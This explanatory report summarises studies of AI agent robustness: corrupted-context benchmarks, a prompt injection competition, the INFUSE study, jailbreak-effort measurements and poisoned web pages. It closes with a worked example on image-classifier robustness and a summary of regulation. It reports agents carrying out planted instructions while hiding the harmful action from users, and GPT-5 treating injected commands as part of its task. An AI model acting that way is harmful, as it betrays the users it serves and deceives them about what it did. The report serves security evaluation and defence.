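In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues studied corrupted context using 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long tasks in ordinary software and gives credit only for complete success.

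Every task had 12 altered versions, each of which changed one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the information carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. The change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something false. A second language model checked that every altered task still had a solution. When information was missing, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

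The table gives the scores of ten models before and after these changes, with the loss as a percentage of the clean score.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Altered | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
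| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |

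The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and by 26.4% on Toolathlon. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as much as Hunyuan-3-High's.

With only 25 tasks and one clean attempt at each, some of these differences are due to luck. Two extra successes would raise a model's clean score by 8 points and also raise its apparent loss, which is measured from that score. This may partly explain why the model with the highest clean score on APEX-Agents lost the most and the one with the lowest lost the least.

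Clean scores were a poor guide to how much a model's score would fall, but they better predicted which models would still do best. The rank correlation between clean and altered scores, calculated from the table, is about 0.65 on APEX-Agents and 0.98 on Toolathlon. Image models tested on new photographs show a similar pattern, probably because in both cases nobody tailored the inputs to a particular model. The main exception is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from first place to seventh on APEX-Agents.

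Xu and colleagues also compared the losses with a general capability index that combines many benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant. The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, but the two DeepSeek models, which are one point apart on the index, lost 4.4% and 46.6% on APEX-Agents. The ten models' rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost independent, so a developer can't assume that robustness on one kind of work carries over to another.

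Changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did the most damage on Toolathlon.

Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points. They suggest this is because a missing tool is obvious, whereas a false description produces no error message. There were only 19 cases of each change, so these drops represent net losses of four tasks and one task.

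They also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the clean task but failed an altered one. In 27 of them, the model's text did not mention that anything might be wrong, and in none of the 30 did it mention that someone might have altered the input. The most common error, in 13 cases, was carrying a false value through to the final answer.

### Planted instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions that would make an agent do something specific, which none of the changes above was meant to do. The company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, and the paper's authors include employees of several developers whose models were tested.

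Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file, that an agent would read while working for someone else. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or about one success per 200 attempts and one per 12. Both models did much worse when results were counted by scenario instead of by attempt. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, therefore withstood 65% of the scenarios by the worst-case standard of robust accuracy.

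Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but with only 13 models, chance could easily produce a correlation this size (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, while attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time. The developer mattered more than the science score. The Claude and GPT families had low attack success rates overall, and within the Claude family, more capable models were also more resistant.

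These rates are rough measures of security. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and anyone could reuse an attack that had worked on another model. However, most models faced a similar number of attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between that number and the success rate.

They call the rates an upper bound because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over all attempts, and a persistent attacker needs only one success. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. The rates also exclude attempts in which the model's reply revealed the harmful action, though telling users that their data has been stolen does little to help them. With those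 attempts included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its official rate.

All 13 models now have successors, which may be much more resistant. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Completing the user's task and the attacker's

Unlike an image classifier, which gives either a right or a wrong answer, an agent under attack can complete the user's task and also do what the attacker wants, so its task score may not show whether the attack worked. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the two outcomes separately for 19 models. They gave agents 40 command-line tasks and planted instructions from 56 attack scenarios in files and other material the agents would encounter. Another language model read the record of each run and judged whether the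 attack had influenced the agent's actions. Separate automatic checks looked for concrete traces, such as a modified password file.

Over 26,220 runs without any added defence, the average success rate across models was 19.6% according to the judge and 15.4% according to the checks. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, judge | Attack success, checks |
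|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview | 92.5% | 69.3% | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 62.6% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 62.5% | 42.5% | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The first three models each completed 37 of the 40 clean tasks, but attacks succeeded more than three times as often against one of them as against another. GPT-5 completed as many tasks under attack as it did without an attack. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it often treated planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. Claude-Haiku-4.5, by contrast, seldom did what the attacker wanted, but the attacks still stopped it from completing many tasks.

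The study's lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude-Sonnet-4.6, is misleading because the model often hit a spending limit and stopped before it had finished. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the figure as robustness. The gap between the two measures of success also calls for caution. People who checked a sample of the runs found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks.

Across the 18 models with a clean score, the correlation between tasks completed and the judge's attack success rate is only 0.07. Nguyen and colleagues found a weak correlation (−0.28) between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A correlation near zero could conceal two opposing effects, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a planted instruction but is also better at carrying one out. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed only 17.5% of the clean tasks, so its fairly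 low attack success rate of 16.8% may be partly due to its limited ability to carry out instructions.

Attack success rates also depend on the system around the model. On a set of tasks where attacks had worked especially well, adding explicit warnings to the agents' instructions cut the average attack success rate for five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Nguyen and colleagues also replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 102 worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because many attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' reruns failed against the same model they had originally worked on.

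### Expert hours as a measure of effort

Sometimes the attacker is the user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Testers often measure the effort of finding a jailbreak by how many hours it takes an expert.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers looked for an attack that would work across a range of requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. The testers have found such an attack for every system they have tested.

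The seven hours for the newer model include the time the testers took to invent an attack, whereas the ten minutes for the older model cover only the use of an attack that was already public. Anyone who learned of the new attack afterwards might also have needed only minutes, until the developer blocked it. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can't block attacks on copies already in circulation.

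Attack time also depends on who is attacking. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, and a more skilled or luckier expert might have been quicker. The measured time is therefore an upper bound on the effort required, like the smallest perturbation that an attack finds. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) of the Institute called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said that his team was working on better ones. The testers also recorded only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

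A single figure for a model can hide large differences between topics. Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Someone who saw only the 5-hour figure would greatly overestimate the model's protection against the other requests.

The Institute attributes such differences mostly to how much work a developer has put into safeguards. Using data from an earlier Gray Swan competition, it compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attack and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, almost exactly the strength that Dziemian and colleagues found later. More capable models did a little better in both competitions, but the difference was far smaller than 40-fold.

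Safeguards can also be outside the model, where a capability benchmark would not measure them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with stricter safeguards on biology and cybersecurity for the general public than for approved users. The two forms should score the same on any benchmark whose questions don't trigger the safeguards.

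### Confidence on poisoned pages

Some newer decision models choose an action in a fraction of a second without writing out their reasoning. Software can use them to operate a web browser. They give a probability with every decision, which a developer could use to set a confidence threshold. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models.

The researchers built 1,440 web pages, each with some figures, a question about them and two to four buttons. On clean pages, a comment box held nothing of interest. On poisoned pages, it held a false claim, either a wrong answer to the question or a misreading of the figures. The figures, the question and the correct button were the same in both versions. The table gives accuracy followed by average confidence.

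| Model | Clean pages | Wrong answer in comment | Wrong meaning in comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8% / 93.0% | 36.8% / 83.4% | 36.6% / 76.0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5% / 95.4% | 80.5% / 86.5% | 27.2% / 79.9% |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0% / 76.6% | 33.8% / 79.4% | 45.0% / 54.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6% / 90.4% | 43.0% / 89.3% | 40.4% / 79.0% |

On clean pages, every model's confidence was close to its accuracy. Li and colleagues measured calibration by sorting decisions into 15 bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more decisions. The average gap across the four models was 2.6 percentage points on clean pages and more than 36 points on each kind of poisoned page.

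Clean accuracy was a poor guide to how Jev handled manipulated pages. From version 1.13 to 1.14, clean accuracy rose by less than two points, while accuracy more than doubled on pages with a wrong answer in the comment and fell by nine points on pages with a wrong meaning.

Claims that gave a wrong answer misled the models more often on hard questions, which the models were less able to work out for themselves. Claims that gave a wrong meaning worked best on easy questions, because the models then calculated correctly from a false starting point. The skill that produced their high clean score therefore also helped this second kind of claim mislead them.

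A confidence threshold worked very well for Jev 1.13 on clean pages and very badly on poisoned ones. Each cell below gives the number of decisions that passed the threshold and the share that were wrong.

| Threshold | Clean pages | Wrong answer in comment | Wrong meaning in comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440 / 5.2% | 1,440 / 63.2% | 1,440 / 63.4% |
| 80% | 1,251 / 0.7% | 924 / 75.3% | 700 / 83.7% |
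| 95% | 1,091 / 0.2% | 484 / 95.9% | 350 / 90.6% |

When the comment gave a wrong answer, the 95% confidence threshold blocked about half of the model's errors but also 510 of its 530 correct decisions. Only 20 of the 484 decisions that passed were correct. The comment evidently raised the model's confidence in decisions that agreed with it and lowered the model's confidence in those that didn't.

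The other models were not all as bad. Luna Decisions got some questions right on the clean page but wrong when it was given a wrong meaning. Its confidence was below 80% in 84% of these new errors, so an 80% threshold would have caught most of them. But when the comment contained a wrong answer, 61% of the new errors had at least 80% confidence, and the same threshold would have missed them. A developer who tested the threshold on only one kind of claim could have misjudged how well it works on the other.

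Instructions can greatly change how often an attack succeeds with little effect on clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues told Jev 1.13 to ignore outside information, the share of poisoned pages on which it chose the attacker's button fell from 61.6% to 10.1%, while its clean accuracy went from 94.8% to 95.4%. But an agent summarising a discussion can't ignore the comments. Telling four models to weigh comments cautiously against the original figures made wrong answers in the comments less effective at misleading them, but made wrong meanings more effective against three of them.

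The researchers then compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general model that is built on the same base and can reason before it answers. They used the cautious instruction and 48 of the questions, each with one clean page and two poisoned pages.

| Model and setting | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on poisoned pages | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 77.1% | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
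| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 87.5% | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low effort | 100% | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | 100% | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

Li and colleagues emphasise the rise from 38.5% to 95.8%, which took fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average, or a sentence or two. More than half of the rise came from switching to the general model with reasoning turned off, so the lack of reasoning can't fully explain the decision model's weakness. Reasoning accounts for the remaining 27 points. These questions needed only simple arithmetic on figures still on the page, and a short check may help an agent much less when it has no trustworthy record to check against.

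## A worked comparison of two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a company has to choose between two image classifiers, A and B. A tester runs both on the same 1,000 photographs, and each classifies 950 correctly. The tester then attacks both models with L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, in units of 1/255 of the pixel range, and counts the photographs that each model still classifies correctly.

| Budget | A, still correct | B, still correct |
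|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 950 | 950 |
| 1 | 610 | 910 |
| 2 | 240 | 850 |
| 4 | 30 | 700 |
| 8 | 0 | 420 |

Two models that each classify 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly could still differ in true accuracy by about two points in either direction, if they make their errors independently. At budget 4, their accuracies differ by 67 points.

The table also gives a rough range for each model's median effort. A gets 390 photographs wrong at budget 1, counting the 50 it got wrong from the start as zero effort, and 760 at budget 2. The 500th falls between these budgets, so A's median effort is between 1 and 2. B gets 300 wrong at budget 4 and 580 at budget 8, so its median is between 4 and 8. Leaving out the 50 initial errors gives the same ranges. B's median is therefore between two and eight times A's. Linear interpolation between the tested budgets puts the medians at about 1.3 and 6.9, a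 ratio of about five.

Accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so B must be ahead at every budget from 1 to 8, including those the tester skipped. The table leaves a little doubt below 1, because A could in principle still get nearly 950 right at a budget of 0.5 when B gets only 910. All of this assumes that the attacks were strong, since a better attack could erase B's lead if B merely masks its gradients.

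### Adding a confidence threshold

The company now decides to accept an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9, and to pass everything else to a person. The tester applies this rule to the clean photographs and to the versions altered at budget 4.

| Photographs | Model | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A | 880 | 10 | 88% | 1.1% |
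| Clean | B | 780 | 8 | 78% | 1.0% |
| Altered | A | 920 | 900 | 92% | 97.8% |
| Altered | B | 560 | 60 | 56% | 10.7% |

Someone who tested the threshold only on clean photographs would probably choose A. Its error rate is practically the same as B's, since ten errors and eight are too few to show a real difference, and it answers 100 more photographs without help.

On clean photographs, the threshold stops 40 of A's 50 errors and 42 of B's 50. On altered photographs, it stops 240 of B's 300 errors (80%) but only 70 of A's 970 (7%), because nearly all of A's wrong answers on them have high confidence.

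Monitoring the rejection rate would not reveal the attack on A, because A rejects fewer photographs under attack than before. B's rejections double, from 220 to 440, and 200 of those 440 are photographs it had classified correctly. The increase warns the company but also doubles the work for the people who check rejected photographs, which may be what some attackers want.

A threshold of 0.9 is stricter for B, which is generally less confident. A fairer test would lower B's threshold until B also accepted 880 clean photographs. The table doesn't show how many wrong answers B would then accept on the altered photographs, but there could be no more than 300, the number B would get wrong if it answered all 1,000 with no threshold. That error rate of 30% is less than a third of A's error rate with a threshold.

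The tester designed the attack only to change the answers. An attack also designed to produce high confidence might get more than 60 wrong answers past B's threshold, but no more than 300 if the count of 700 is exact.

### When accuracy alone would be enough

B is as accurate as A on clean photographs, so any risk of attack is a reason to prefer B. Real robust models are usually less accurate on clean inputs, by 4 to 14 points on average in Bunzel's matched comparisons. Suppose the only alternative to A is model C, which gets 900 of the clean photographs right and 700 of the photographs altered at budget 4.

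Let q be the share of incoming photographs that someone has altered at budget 4. The two models' overall accuracies are then:

- A: 0.95(1 − q) + 0.03q = 0.95 − 0.92q
- C: 0.90(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.90 − 0.20q

They are equal when 0.05 = 0.72q, so the break-even share is 0.05/0.72, or about 7%. Below it A makes fewer errors, and above it C does. In general, if g is the gap in clean accuracy and r is the gap in accuracy under attack, the break-even share is

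q = g / (g + r).

Here g is 0.05 and r is 0.67.

Errors that an attacker causes may also do more harm than ordinary ones. A bank loses money when it accepts a forged cheque, whereas wrongly flagging a genuine one annoys a customer. If an error under attack does k times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes g/(g + kr). With k = 10 it is 0.05/6.75, or about 0.7%. The table gives the results for 10,000 photographs, with the harm from one ordinary error as the unit.

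| Share attacked | Errors, A | Errors, C | Cost if k = 10, A | Cost if k = 10, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 592 | 1,020 | 1,465 | 1,290 |
| 7% | 1,144 | 1,140 | 7,255 | 3,030 |
| 10% | 1,420 | 1,200 | 10,150 | 3,900 |

At 1%, A makes far fewer errors but already costs more.

So the company can choose between A and C on clean accuracy alone if it can be confident that q is well below the break-even share. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, accepts the same exception, saying that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if an attack is very unlikely and an error under attack would do little harm.

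The 7% break-even share is only as accurate as the test results used to calculate it. Sampling error alone could put the clean gap anywhere from about 2.7 to 7.3 points, and the break-even share between about 4% and 10%. The error would be larger if the test used a weak attack. If a stronger attack reduced C's 700 to 400, the break-even share would rise to 12%.

### Estimating how often attacks happen

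Few companies will know their q. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a real case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. The detector sent pages it classified with low confidence to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that someone had manipulated to evade the detector.

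That is 2.2%, between the two break-even shares above. At that rate, A would be the better choice if all errors were equally harmful, and C would be better if errors under attack were ten times as harmful. But the 2.2% is a share of only the pages the detector was uncertain about, so it leaves out every manipulated page that the detector classified with confidence. If the detector behaved like A, that would be most of the manipulated pages.

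The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimised perturbations like those in the example. A company with attackers like these would need to measure accuracy under cropping and blurring, and use that in the formula instead of accuracy at budget 4.

Carlini and colleagues expect people to attack a system for as long as they gain from its errors, so q also depends partly on which model the company chooses. Suppose an attempt costs an attacker $40 and a success pays $100. An attempt on A succeeds 97% of the time, for an average profit of $57. An attempt on C succeeds 30% of the time, for an average loss of $10. Attackers would keep attacking A and might leave C alone.

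It is then fair to compare A under many attacks with C under few. If nobody attacks C, its accuracy stays at 90%, and A falls below that once attackers alter 5.4% of its inputs. If they alter half of them, A's accuracy is 49%. A low q measured before A went into service, or in its first quiet months, would therefore be a poor guide to q later on. Vassilev and colleagues make a related argument for adversarial testing before release, which can't guarantee security but can close off enough routes to make an attack harder than would-be attackers are willing or able to carry out.

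C's advantage shrinks if attackers can keep reusing one of its 300 vulnerable photographs, because the 30% success rate is an average over all 1,000 photographs.

Measuring worst-case behavior is also useful when q is zero. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails by chance once in a billion runs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search might find one, and if a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance won't cause a failure either.

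### What to report beside accuracy

A report on model B that followed the main recommendations of Carlini and colleagues would include at least the following:

- **Clean accuracy.** 95.0%, give or take 1.4 points, on 1,000 photographs.
- **Threat model.** The attacker knows the whole model, may change every pixel value by up to the budget, and wants any wrong answer.
- **Accuracy at each budget.** 91%, 85%, 70% and 42% at budgets 1, 2, 4 and 8.
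- **Effort.** A median between 4 and 8.
- **Rejection.** Coverage and error among accepted answers at the chosen threshold.
- **Attacks.** Every attack tried, with its settings, including at least one designed for this particular model.

Carlini and colleagues want the curve to continue until the attack succeeds on every input. B's results are incomplete by this standard, because B still classifies 420 photographs correctly at the largest budget tested.

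For models that reject inputs, they recommend showing how clean accuracy falls as the threshold changes. In the example, that would make A look better than B. The report also needs the same figures for altered inputs, preferably from an attack designed to get past the threshold.

They also want testers to combine attacks input by input, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks on B at the same budget each leave 800 photographs correct, the number that survive both could be anywhere from 650 to 800.

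The drop in accuracy under attack can also mislead when it is reported alone. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) notes that researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on unaltered and on perturbed data, and count a smaller difference as better. At budget 4, B loses 25 points and C loses 20, so C is more robust by this measure. But both models get 700 altered photographs right, and B gets 50 more unaltered ones right than C. A model that gave every photograph the same label would lose no accuracy at all. A report should therefore give both accuracies, not just the difference.

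Vassilev and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating accuracy and robustness together, on a plot with one on each axis. B is at least as good as A and C on both axes, so neither is worth choosing if B is available. A and C are each better than the other on one axis, so the choice between them depends on q and on the consequences of errors. A model's developer usually doesn't know these, but its buyer might, which is a good reason to publish the separate figures.

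Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically and call it neither necessary nor sufficient. It dates from February 2019, before AutoAttack existed.

More recent official guidance is less demanding. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a draft of a voluntary NIST standard for the documents that developers publish with their models. Its base template requires only the field that identifies the model. "Evaluation" is optional, so a document could conform to that template without giving even clean accuracy. An annex offers a more detailed, optional profile. The draft covers the model's architecture and parameters but not the components around it, which would probably exclude a rule for rejecting low-confidence answers.

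Two other documents from the summer of 2026 do not specify tests for input manipulation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, offers organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on evaluations from an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes adversarial probing for vulnerabilities.

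Even a claim of robustness may not refer to attacks. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the advocacy group told NIST to clarify the word, because it can mean either resistance to manipulation or steady performance across test conditions. The distinction matters for the models in *OODRobustBench*, where the one that did better on shifted photographs did worse under attack.

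### What the EU AI Act requires

European law treats accuracy and resistance to manipulation as separate requirements. Article 15, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately and requires a suitable level of each from any high-risk system. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or decide university admissions, and AI in products such as medical devices.

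The Act uses "robustness" differently from machine-learning researchers. Under Article 15, it means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Resistance to people who deliberately try to change a system's outputs comes under cybersecurity, where the article lists adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues explain that intent separates the two. Accuracy on foggy photographs would therefore count towards robustness, while what researchers call robust accuracy would count towards cybersecurity. A provider could truthfully describe model A as accurate, and perhaps even as robust in the Act's sense, although it failed on 97% of photographs altered at budget 4.

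Providers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't set a minimum for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues add that it doesn't specify what part accuracy should play in measuring the other two, and they call on standards bodies and the Commission to settle this.

They also find that the wording is slightly stricter for accidents than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attackers, perhaps because a provider has less control over what attackers do. The law doesn't require complete protection. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so A would be harder to justify if models like B were generally available.

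None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring (Annex III of the Act).
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I).

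Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
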